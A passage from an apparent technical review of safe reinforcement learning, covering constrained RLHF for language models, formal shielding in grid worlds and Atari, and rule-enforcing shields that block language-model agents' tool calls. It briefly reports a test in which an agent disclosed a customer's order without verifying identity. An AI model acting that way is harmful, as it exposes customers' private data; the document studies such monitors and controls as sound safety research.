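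On the paper's own evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 did not refuse everything to achieve this, and human ratings of its helpfulness were 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B's, equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons. Its harmlessness ratings were 238 points higher, equivalent to winning about 80%.

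The 2.45% figure is more convincing because it came from people rather than the cost model. The constraint's contribution to the improvement is less clear, because each round also brought new data and some of the evaluation prompts came from the same attacks that supplied training prompts. In a narrower comparison, Dai and colleagues relabelled the first-round answers with single preferences and ran ordinary RLHF on them. The model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This supports combining separate labels with a cost limit, but does not show which mattered more.

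### Seven fixed penalties

Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Low weights produced less harmless models, and high weights produced less helpful ones. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than Safe RLHF.

This is a more thorough test than the three fixed penalties in the 2017 CPO experiments. It is also slightly puzzling, because in theory the right fixed weight should do just as well. In the earlier example of fast and slow actions, no fixed price could make the agent choose the fast action exactly a quarter of the time. RLHF differs because of its penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting one. For a fixed λ, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*,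 derive, there is then a single best policy:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp((r − λc) / β)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r and c are the reward and cost of answer y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the drift penalty. As λ rises, the average cost falls smoothly. In the fast-and-slow example, with β = 1 and a reference model that picks each action half the time, a fixed λ (about 7.1) gives the fast action a probability of exactly 0.25.

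A multiplier's main advantage is that it searches for the weight automatically. The seven weights tested were far apart, so the best one may have been between them. Changing the weight during training might also help a network, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of a better final weight.

### When the cost model is wrong

The constraint applies to the cost model's scores, so it is only as reliable as those scores. Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds. It correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and correctly identified the more harmful answer in a pair 70.44% of the time. The first-round cost model had reached 95.62% on safety classification. Accuracy fell to 84.54% for the second-round model, whose data included answers to the new attacks, the harder prompts on which a safety constraint matters most.

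Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one example, a user asked how a character in a novel could pick a lock, and the reply said that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that it is better to call a locksmith. The cost model gave this harmless reply a score of 0.80, where scores above zero mean unsafe.

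They argue that the rankings can push a safe answer's score above zero merely because other answers are safer, since five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every pair, so it has twenty label terms for the ten comparisons. If each of five safe answers had its own adjustable score, as in a table, minimising that loss would keep all five below zero. A neural network shares its weights across answers, so it can still score a safe answer above zero, but not because comparisons outnumber labels.

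Pandit and colleagues replaced the rankings with safe-or-unsafe labels and measured about 92% agreement with human safety judgements. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found it much less effective at making answers harmless. The two teams used different data and training methods, so it remains unclear whether rankings help or hurt.

### Testing a model before accepting it

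High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) adds a statistical test at the end of training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set some prompts aside and train on the rest, with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost. They then compute an upper bound on the model's average cost from the m prompts they set aside:

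mean cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence the developer wants. If the bound is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

The algorithm guarantees, with a probability the developer chooses, such as 90%, that it will not return a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This guarantee applies to neural networks and doesn't depend on how training went. It assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users who rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection would weaken the guarantee.

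The guarantee still concerns an average. If the model with 95 harmless and 5 harmful answers were tested on 100 prompts, its upper bound at 90% confidence would be about 0.25, and it would fail. With 4,000 prompts and the same proportions, the bound would be −0.13 and the model would pass. The larger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise, but 5% of the answers are still just as harmful.

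Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, without the label terms. The theorem holds for the resulting scores, but the rankings don't determine which score marks the boundary of harm, so it may not be 0.

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials on the smallest, with the permitted failure rate set at 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would produce no failures about 4% of the time. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46% of 100 test prompts and more harmful on 29%, with ties on the rest.

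### Limiting the worst answers

A direct response to the averaging problem is to limit the upper end of the cost distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's. They sort each model's answers by cost, measure how far the new model improves on the reference at each rank, and require a minimum total improvement. The developer can give more weight to the worst answers. One version counts only those, using conditional value at risk. For the model in the running example, the average cost of the worst 5% of answers is 15, and making the other answers more polite would not lower it.

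The constraint adds up the ranks where the new model is better and ignores those where it is worse, so a reduction in risk is guaranteed only if the latter disappear. Chittepu and colleagues observe that they typically shrink toward zero during training, but the theorem does not establish this.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version focused on the worst answers produced 97% safe answers, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 92% for a version that weighted all ranks equally. These percentages come from the same cost model that guided training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the version focused on the worst answers won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

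### A fixed penalty for breaking the limit

Pandit and colleagues also removed the multiplier. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

with a fixed λ. Unlike the seven fixed weights above, this penalty vanishes whenever the model is within its limit. In the fast-and-slow example, any λ above 6 works. Below p = 0.25 the agent gains by going fast more often, above it the penalty outweighs the gain, and the best choice is exactly 0.25. The designer needs a large enough penalty but does not have to find the precise one, and no multiplier is left to oscillate.

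The certificate is a theorem that, at the exact optimum, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, λ would have to be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues use a fixed, moderate λ chosen without reference to R, and training a neural network may not reach the optimum, so the theorem does not certify the finished model. They criticise Lagrangian methods for lacking guarantees on individual answers, but their constraint also covers only the average.

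A less prominent change, limiting costs to between 0 and 1, does help because harmless answers can't have negative costs that offset the costs of harmful ones. If the average cost is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or more. Human raters preferred the method's answers to those of the alternatives in about 60% of comparisons, both on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The cost model was a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

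### Returning to a rule for every answer

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. The drift penalty again gives a formula for the best policy, which sets the probability of every unsafe answer to zero and reweights the reference model's safe answers by reward. If the reference model gives an unsafe answer 60% probability and two equally helpful safe answers 30% and 10%, the best policy gives them 0%, 75% and 25%.

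They approach this policy through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. DPO needs no reward model and no trial and error. SafeDPO changes only the pairs:

1. If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
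3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the original objective, but Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged.

The theorem gives a guarantee for individual answers, which none of the average-cost methods can offer. It assumes that the reference model always has some chance of giving a safe answer and that the labels are correct. A standard language model can't reach the optimum the theorem describes, because the network's final step gives every token a probability above zero. Unsafe answers can therefore become extremely unlikely but never impossible. The model also trains on only a finite set of pairs and has to generalise from them to other prompts.

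SafeDPO keeps the constraint from safe reinforcement learning but does not use reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 labelled pairs and tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. In their conference slides, they report safety close to 100%, "at the cost of conservativeness".

### Constraints on a frozen model

Two other methods do not change the language model's weights. The first, SaP (Safety Polytope), constrains the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes before choosing a token. Chen and colleagues learn a set of linear inequalities from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Activations that satisfy all of them form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Before each token, SaP checks whether the current activations are inside this region. If they are not, it looks for the smallest change that would bring them inside, and generation continues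 from there.

The idea comes from earlier work on learning constraints in CMDPs from demonstrations. Given several policies known to be safe, any mixture of them is also safe, so their average behaviour marks out a region guaranteed to be safe. Computing the exact boundary is feasible only in a few dimensions. The number of steps grows roughly as N^(d/2) for N examples in d dimensions, so 1,000 examples require about 10^6 steps in four dimensions and 10^15 in ten. Because language models use thousands of dimensions, Chen and colleagues instead train a classifier with flat boundaries, which does not provide the same guarantee.

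SaP was trained on examples of the three most effective of nine kinds of attack, then tested against all nine on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It reduced successful attacks more than most of the other defences and left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. On its own test data, it classified activations correctly 84% to 91% of the time. An ordinary neural network of the same size was more accurate on all three models, so SaP's flat boundaries make the constraints easier to interpret but reduce accuracy.

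The second method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), applies the multiplier when the model is used instead of during training. Chittepu and colleagues use a small set of prompts to estimate the λ at which the average cost would just meet the limit. They find it by binary search, which works because the cost only falls as λ rises. The model then writes several answers to each new prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost.

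Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as solving the average-cost problem. However, their formula describes a policy that reweights every possible answer, and choosing the best of a few samples only approximates that policy. They describe using the same λ to guide individual tokens as a heuristic.

In tests on 3-billion-parameter models, the estimated λ met the limit with little loss of helpfulness, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. For the Llama model, λ was 0.6. Among the methods that don't change the model's weights, choosing between complete answers gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored higher than SafeDPO on helpfulness with the scoring networks and about the same with GPT-4o-mini. Safe RLHF, the oldest constrained method in the comparison, had the best balance of all the methods in both evaluations.

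### Language models on the four tests

Constrained training of language models takes similar resources to ordinary RLHF, plus an extra network and more labels. The models in these studies have at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Dai and colleagues also tested only single answers to single prompts, and left longer conversations to future work. An agent that runs commands may do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, and scoring a single answer would not detect this.

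The guarantees survive in narrower forms. HC-RLHF has the strongest one for a finished network, but it covers an average of learned scores. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat constrained reinforcement learning as a special case of a broader problem and test their algorithm on language-model safety. They prove convergence to the global optimum in a tabular setting with a known model of the task. For other policies, they prove convergence only to a point where small changes bring no further improvement. That weaker result also assumes an objective that is curved in the multiplier, a condition the ordinary Lagrangian does not meet because it is linear in the multiplier.

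Constrained training has done better against simple baselines in language models than in robot control. Safe RLHF beat training with each of seven fixed weights on the cost penalty and, in later experiments by another team, selection among several answers. A stronger baseline would be a filter that runs the cost model on each finished answer and replaces any that scores above zero. The filter would have the same scoring errors, but it would apply the original rule to every answer instead of to an average.

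None of these studies documents a deployed system trained under an explicit cost limit. The developers' methods they mention use weights or rules. Dai and colleagues write that the approach in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, requires manual adjustment of the weights between reward and cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu and colleagues, lists Llama 2, DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's rule-based rewards as examples of mixing separate reward models heuristically. These examples date from 2022 to 2024, and companies do not publish every detail of their training, so they don't show what developers did in 2025 and 2026.

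## Shielding from grid worlds to Atari games

A shield blocks or replaces any action that could lead to breaking a formal rule, rather than limiting an average cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to construct a shield automatically from a precise statement of the rule and a simplified finite model of the environment, called an abstraction.

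### The rule and the abstraction

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second and, while the inflow valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also hold each new setting for at least three seconds.

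Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100), and half of the valve rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

In words, if the valve is open now and closed in one second, it must also be closed in two seconds and in three. The method handles only safety rules, meaning rules for which any violation is complete at some definite moment. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the tank eventually fills up" is not, because however long the tank stays half empty, it might still fill later.

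A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and records only what matters to the rule. Here that includes the valve's setting and how long the valve has been in it. A second automaton, the abstraction, limits how the water level can change but doesn't assign probabilities. If the level is 50 litres and the valve is open, the next level can be anything from 50 to 52. The abstraction leaves out energy use, which affects the reward but not the rule.

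### Solving the safety game

Shielding then treats the two automata as a game between the controller and the environment. Each second, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the controller picks a valve setting. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. For the tank, this game has 602 states.

The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, the computer starts with every state that does not break the rule. It then removes each state from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. For an open valve, simple arithmetic gives the result.

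| Seconds the valve still has to stay open | Highest safe level (litres) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 |
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 95 |
| 3 (about to open) | 93 |

The controller can close the valve at 99 litres, which stops the level from rising. Each second that the valve must stay open may add 2 litres, so it lowers the highest safe level for opening the valve by 2. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once the valve closes, the tank may lose up to 3 litres before the valve can reopen, so when the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

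The shield's advantage is that it accounts for later steps. If the valve opens when the tank holds 94 litres, the tank breaks no rule for the first two seconds, but it could overflow one second later, when it would be too late to prevent it.

### Before or after the learner

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It also works with a policy that has already been trained without a shield.

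When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, it is unclear what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent for the proposal or crediting the proposed action with the replacement's reward. With the second option, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions because the shield replaces them with good ones. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe actions either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

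### The correctness argument

Every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the game inside the region, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only such actions. A run that starts in the region therefore stays there, and since no state in the region breaks the rule, the run never breaks it.

This argument holds for any learner, whether it is a table, a neural network with billions of weights or a program that acts at random. The bound for Constrained Policy Optimization, by contrast, depends on how far each update moves the policy.

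The argument does assume that the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93, which could bring the level to 102. A more cautious abstraction that assumed an inflow of up to 5 litres a second would avoid this, but the shield would then forbid opening the valve above 84.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, no later choice could remove the resulting risk of breaking the rule. The real environment may be less dangerous than the abstraction allows for, so a crude abstraction can still cause many unnecessary blocks.

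### From a table to Seaquest

The first experiments used tabular Q-learning in two grid worlds, one with bombs and one with a moving opponent. Computing the shields from exact models of the grids took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded agents were penalized for breaking the rules. The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, partly because they could submit three ranked actions and learn from each one that the shield rejected.

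The next experiment used a simulated car driven by a deep Q-network (DQN). The network received the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only information about which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The largest test was Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out. Another forbade it to surface without divers on board while it still had enough oxygen. The shielded DQN never broke either rule and scored about the same as it did without a shield.

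The DQN's only input was the screen, but the researchers computed the shield's inputs from the simulator's internal state. The experiment shows that a shield can control a network that learns from pixels, but not that the shield can get its own information from pixels. If a second neural network had to read the oxygen gauge, its mistakes could break the guarantee.

The rules also involved only depth, oxygen and the number of divers. They did not cover the sharks and enemy submarines that make the game dangerous.

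### Ghosts that move at random

Absolute rules are often impossible to satisfy when the environment is random. In Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, every available move may carry some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compute the risk of each move and block those that are much riskier than the safest one. A move passes if

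δ × (risk of this move) ≤ (risk of the safest move)

Each risk is calculated as if the player makes the safest choices afterwards. If the safest move has a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield permits moves with a risk of up to 4%. It permits only the safest moves when δ is 1 and every move when δ is 0.

To compute the risks, they estimate how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. They then use probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from a complete model. A typical maze has about 10^50 states. Which dots remain affects the score but not the danger, so they can ignore it and reduce the number to about 10^12. That is still too many to check at once, so they treat each ghost separately, look only ten steps ahead and split the work into many checks of about a million states each.

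| Maze | Ghosts | Computing time | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9×7 | 1 | 10 minutes | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | 18 minutes | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | 61 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

The largest maze needed 269,426 checks, and Jansen and colleagues put the computing time at about six hours on a single processor core. The shield raised the average score in that maze from −129 to 340, but the player still never won a game. The shield looks ten steps ahead, which is too few to stop three or four ghosts from surrounding the player.

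The learner in these experiments was also very simple, estimating values from three hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest dot. The experiments show how far model checking could scale in 2020, but they do not test shielding with a deep network.

### Five steps of foresight on Atari

Most Atari games are much harder to model than Pac-Man's maze because their rules are hidden in the game's code. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues used the emulator, the program that imitates the console, instead of an abstract model of the game.

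"Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience" defines 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Some are general, such as not losing a life, and others are specific to one game, such as not overheating the gun in Assault. The life counter, the score or the colours of particular pixels show when a property has been violated.

They then tested seven sets of agents trained with five leading algorithms, including DQN. Each game started after one of 30 delays and was deterministic from then on, so following all 30 runs gave an exact answer for those starting points. An agent satisfied a property only if it had no violations in any run.

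Of the 301 combinations of agent set and property, 72 passed. Every agent violated the same 24 of the 43 properties, and all of them satisfied only 4. Three of those 4 were what Giacobbe and colleagues call minimal properties, which a player has to satisfy to score even 10% of the human level. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (the correlation was 0.69), but even high-scoring agents were not reliably safe. All the agents sometimes overheated the gun in Assault, although a player can always prevent this by not firing.

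The remedy was a bounded-prescience shield, which looks a fixed number of steps, H, into the future:

1. Simulate the agent's own choices for the next H steps.
2. If no violation occurs, let the agent proceed.
3. Otherwise, go back and search for a sequence of H safe steps, trying the agent's preferred actions first.
4. If there is no such sequence, let the agent do what it was going to do.

Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if its violations always result from actions in the last ten frames. Examples of such violations are overheating the gun and stepping out of bounds in a basketball game. With H = 5 and no further training, DQN and a stronger agent called IQN satisfied all the shallow properties in all 30 runs.

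Most of the other properties did not improve. For DQN, 26 of the 43 properties had no safe runs with or without the shield. For IQN, 21 had none.

Looking further ahead quickly becomes impractical. With 18 possible actions, there are up to 1.9 million sequences of 5 steps and 3.6 trillion sequences of 10. The search is usually much shorter because the agent's own plan is safe in most states, but the worst case grows exponentially. In Bowling, one property requires the ball to hit at least one pin, and a miss comes hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it. Looking even 100 steps ahead would involve up to 10^125 sequences.

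A fixed horizon also gives a weaker guarantee than a winning region. In the water tank, a shield that looked two seconds ahead would permit opening the valve at 94 litres, and the tank could overflow in the third second. The states in a winning region are safe indefinitely, but computing the region requires someone to supply a model small enough to solve.

The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward on average. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had not removed the violations because avoiding them added so little reward.

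### Learned world models

Outside a game, an agent usually can't copy its surroundings and try out several futures, but it can learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) built a shield on DreamerV2, an agent that learns such a model from screen images and trains its policy on runs the model generates.

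Before each action, the system simulates 512 futures of 15 steps. Networks called safety critics estimate safety violations beyond those steps, which extends the shield's horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. If more than about 1% of the futures look unsafe, a backup policy trained only to minimise violations takes over. The method needs neither an abstraction nor access to the emulator's future states, but someone still has to label unsafe states during training.

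| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The violation counts are totals over 40 million frames of training, from one run per setting. Violations fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest, but thousands remained. The rules were stricter than in the 2017 Seaquest experiment because being hit by an enemy now counted as a violation. The world model and backup policy also start untrained, so they can offer little protection early on, and they learn what a violation is from examples.

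The mathematical guarantee assumes a perfect world model. Under that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, bounds the error from imagining a limited number of futures. For example, 185 futures are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.09 with 90% confidence. Goodall and Belardinelli leave bounding the difference between the model and the game to future work, and they acknowledge that their method loses the strict guarantees of earlier shields.

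*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) tries to recover some of those guarantees. The agent may take an action only if the backup policy could then keep the probability of ever breaking the rule below a small threshold. The thresholds for all steps add up to the total risk the designer accepts.

The guarantee depends on what information the agent has. If it has the exact transition probabilities, it is safe from the start of training. If it estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns only a safety critic, the guarantee is that learning converges. All three results are for tabular tasks. The deep version, which uses DreamerV3, has a guarantee only if the world model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often events occur.

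The calibration condition is hard to meet when the permitted risk is small. A total risk of 1% spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows 0.001% per step, or one in 100,000. A few hundred simulated futures are too few to measure a risk that small, and a learned model may well be least accurate about events that rarely appear in its training data.

### Small risks that add up

Even with a perfect model, the rule that Jansen and colleagues used in Pac-Man does not limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. In the first two steps, the agent chooses each time between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of failure. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk.

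The safest route has a total risk of 10%. Taking one risky action and then acting safely gives 19%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the risky action at both steps, because 19% is less than twice 10%. An agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The shield calculates each action's risk as if the agent will act safely afterwards, but doesn't enforce this.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a limit on total risk while permitting every policy that meets the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, which always leads to failure, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, whichever room it is. But when the agent chooses the fatal action in A, the shield has no information about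 what the agent would have done in B. If the shield permits the fatal action in both rooms, the total risk may reach 100%. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

Absolute rules avoid this problem because whether an action can lead to failure does not depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere.

They build up the shield gradually. It starts by permitting only the safest actions and adds others one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy it would then permit still meets the limit. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit on the risk of failure, an agent trained only for reward had a 24% risk. A shield that compared each action's risk with that of the safest action permitted everything the agent tried, so the risk stayed at 24%. The classical shield eliminated the risk but permitted only 21% of the agent's choices.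 The new shield permitted 66%, with a risk of exactly 20%.

These experiments used models with 15 to about 87,000 states, and the method requires the exact transition probabilities.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for exact probabilities. The method samples each action many times in a simulator and computes a range for each transition probability that contains the true value with high confidence. The shield then uses the worst values within those ranges. If the ranges are correct, the limit on total risk also holds in the real environment. In the experiments, the confidence that all the ranges were correct was 95%.

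This shield also avoids the difficulty with the two rooms because it requires more information from the agent. The agent has a budget of permitted risk, which it must divide among the possible next states before each step. Before the coin toss, it could assign a risk of 100% to A and 0% to B, or the reverse, since both average 50%. The shield can then enforce that division without having to infer what the agent would have done in the other room. However, the implementation spreads any spare risk evenly instead of letting the agent choose.

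The models are again small. The Pac-Man version has a 7×10 map and one ghost, and its abstraction has 4,624 states. The other abstractions range from a few hundred states to about 5,000, counting the memory the rules require. The largest tests used 20,000 samples for each action in each state, or more than 92 million samples per action for Pac-Man. With too few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. Shields that used the best single estimate of each probability avoided this problem, but they often broke the limit when samples were scarce.

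### Shielding on the four tests

Shielding works with a neural network of any size, because the shield deals only with the actions the network outputs. The shield's own model limits the method. In 2020, Jansen and colleagues covered about 10^12 states by looking only ten steps ahead, while the 2026 methods that limit the risk of a whole run have handled at most about 87,000 states. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 tutorial by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, uses a miniature Pac-Man with one ghost as its running example. Shielding therefore passes the first test only when the part of the task that matters for safety is small and someone can describe it.

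Where such a description exists, shielding keeps its original guarantee completely in the move to deep learning, unlike constrained training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, says that shielding "ensures provable safety", which is accurate for a classical shield with a correct abstraction. The Atari shield that looks five steps ahead guarantees safety only for those five steps, and a shield based on a learned world model has no guarantee unless someone can establish how accurate the model is.

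There is little evidence that shielding beats simple baselines. In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not reach the shielded agent's reward. A short handwritten rule would be a stronger baseline, but neither Alshiekh and colleagues nor Giacobbe and colleagues compared shielding with one. The water-tank shield amounts to a few thresholds that an engineer could work out on paper, and a rule against firing when the heat bar is nearly full might well have protected the gun in Assault. Automatic synthesis has a clearer advantage when several rules interact over time, because people can easily overlook a combination that leads to trouble later.

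All these experiments took place in games and simulators, so they provide no evidence of deployment. Shields may be better suited to language models that use software tools than to Atari agents, since a program can read the models' commands exactly.

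## Rule-enforcing shields around language-model agents

A customer-service agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, such as looking up a customer or refunding an order. Each call has a name from a short list and arguments of declared types, and the agent leaves a log of its calls and their results. The log holds most of what a program needs to check rules about the sequence of calls, so the shield, unlike the one in Seaquest, doesn't depend on a simulator's internal state.

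The set of actions is small only if we count tools and ignore their arguments. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MENTOR* that arguments often range over unbounded sets, such as all possible strings, so a shield can't list every action and mark it safe or unsafe. But it can check each proposed call against formulas that limit the arguments.

### From a sentence to a blocked call

Suppose a shop requires its agent to verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. A direct translation into temporal logic is

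¬refund W verify

Here ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the condition on the left holds until the event on the right occurs, or forever if it never does. The formula forbids refunds until the agent calls the verification tool.

That is weaker than what the shop intended. A failed attempt at verification is still a call to the tool, and customers who prove their own identity have no right to someone else's refund. A better formula mentions the result and the customer:

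G(refund(o) → O verified(owner(o)))

G again means "at every step from now on", and O means "at this step or an earlier one". verified(c) is true at a step where the tool confirms that the user is customer c, and owner(o) is the customer who placed order o, according to the shop's database. In the run below, Ana placed order 17 and Ben placed order 18.

| Step | Proposed call | Verified so far | Shield's response |
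| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Refund order 17 | Nobody | Block, and tell the agent to verify the customer |
| 2 | Verify a mistyped email address | Nobody | Allow (the tool finds no customer) |
| 3 | Refund order 17 | Nobody | Block |
| 4 | Verify Ana's email address | Nobody | Allow (the tool returns Ana) |
| 5 | Refund order 17 | Ana | Allow |
| 6 | Refund order 18 | Ana | Block |

The simpler formula would have allowed the refunds at steps 3 and 6. To enforce the better formula, the shield only has to store which customers the agent has verified, regardless of the conversation's length or the model's size.

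*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar rule for showing order details. Its system, Agent-C, requires that an earlier lookup succeeded, that the customer matches the order's owner, and that the order exists. The researchers also tried DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. In one test, the agent under DynaGuard disclosed an order to a simulated customer without checking the customer's identity.

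### Four ways to write and enforce rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response. One rule, for example, makes the agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), published the same month, extracts its rules from policy documents.

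| System | Source of the rules | What it checks | Response to a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | People, or a model given examples | Coded conditions on the action and the run so far | Stop, ask the user, take a preset action or have the model reconsider |
| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o, from policy documents | Weighted temporal-logic rules for that type of action | Label the action unsafe and explain which rules it breaks |
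| Agent-C | People, using predicates such as Before and After | Order of calls, arguments, earlier results and stored data | Discard the call and have the model generate another |
| MENTOR | Claude Opus 5, from a procedural manual | Order of calls, arguments and unfinished duties | Block the call and suggest a permitted one |

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 risky coding instructions. The agent tried to run a program for 422 of them, and AgentSpec's handwritten rules flagged 333 of the programs. The researchers inspected these, judged 58 harmless, and let them run. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

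In ShieldAgent, breaking a rule counts against an action but does not always block it. The system gives each rule a weight, learned from labelled examples, because GPT-4o may have extracted some rules wrongly. It then assigns one probability to taking the action and another to not taking it, each proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules that choice satisfies. It permits the action if the first probability minus the second is at least a threshold ε. Suppose ε is −0.1, and acting breaks one rule while not acting breaks none. If the rule's weight is 2, the probabilities are 12% and 88%, the difference is −0.76, and the action is blocked. If the weight is 0.1, the difference is −0.05 and the action passes.

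ShieldAgent correctly judged roughly 91% of about 3,000 recorded web-agent runs. It raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs and identified 90.1% of the broken rules. In live use on six websites, it raised the share of completed tasks that complied with policy, from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab and from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site. Chen and colleagues calculated these shares only among completed tasks, so the figures don't measure how many tasks the shield prevented the agent from completing.

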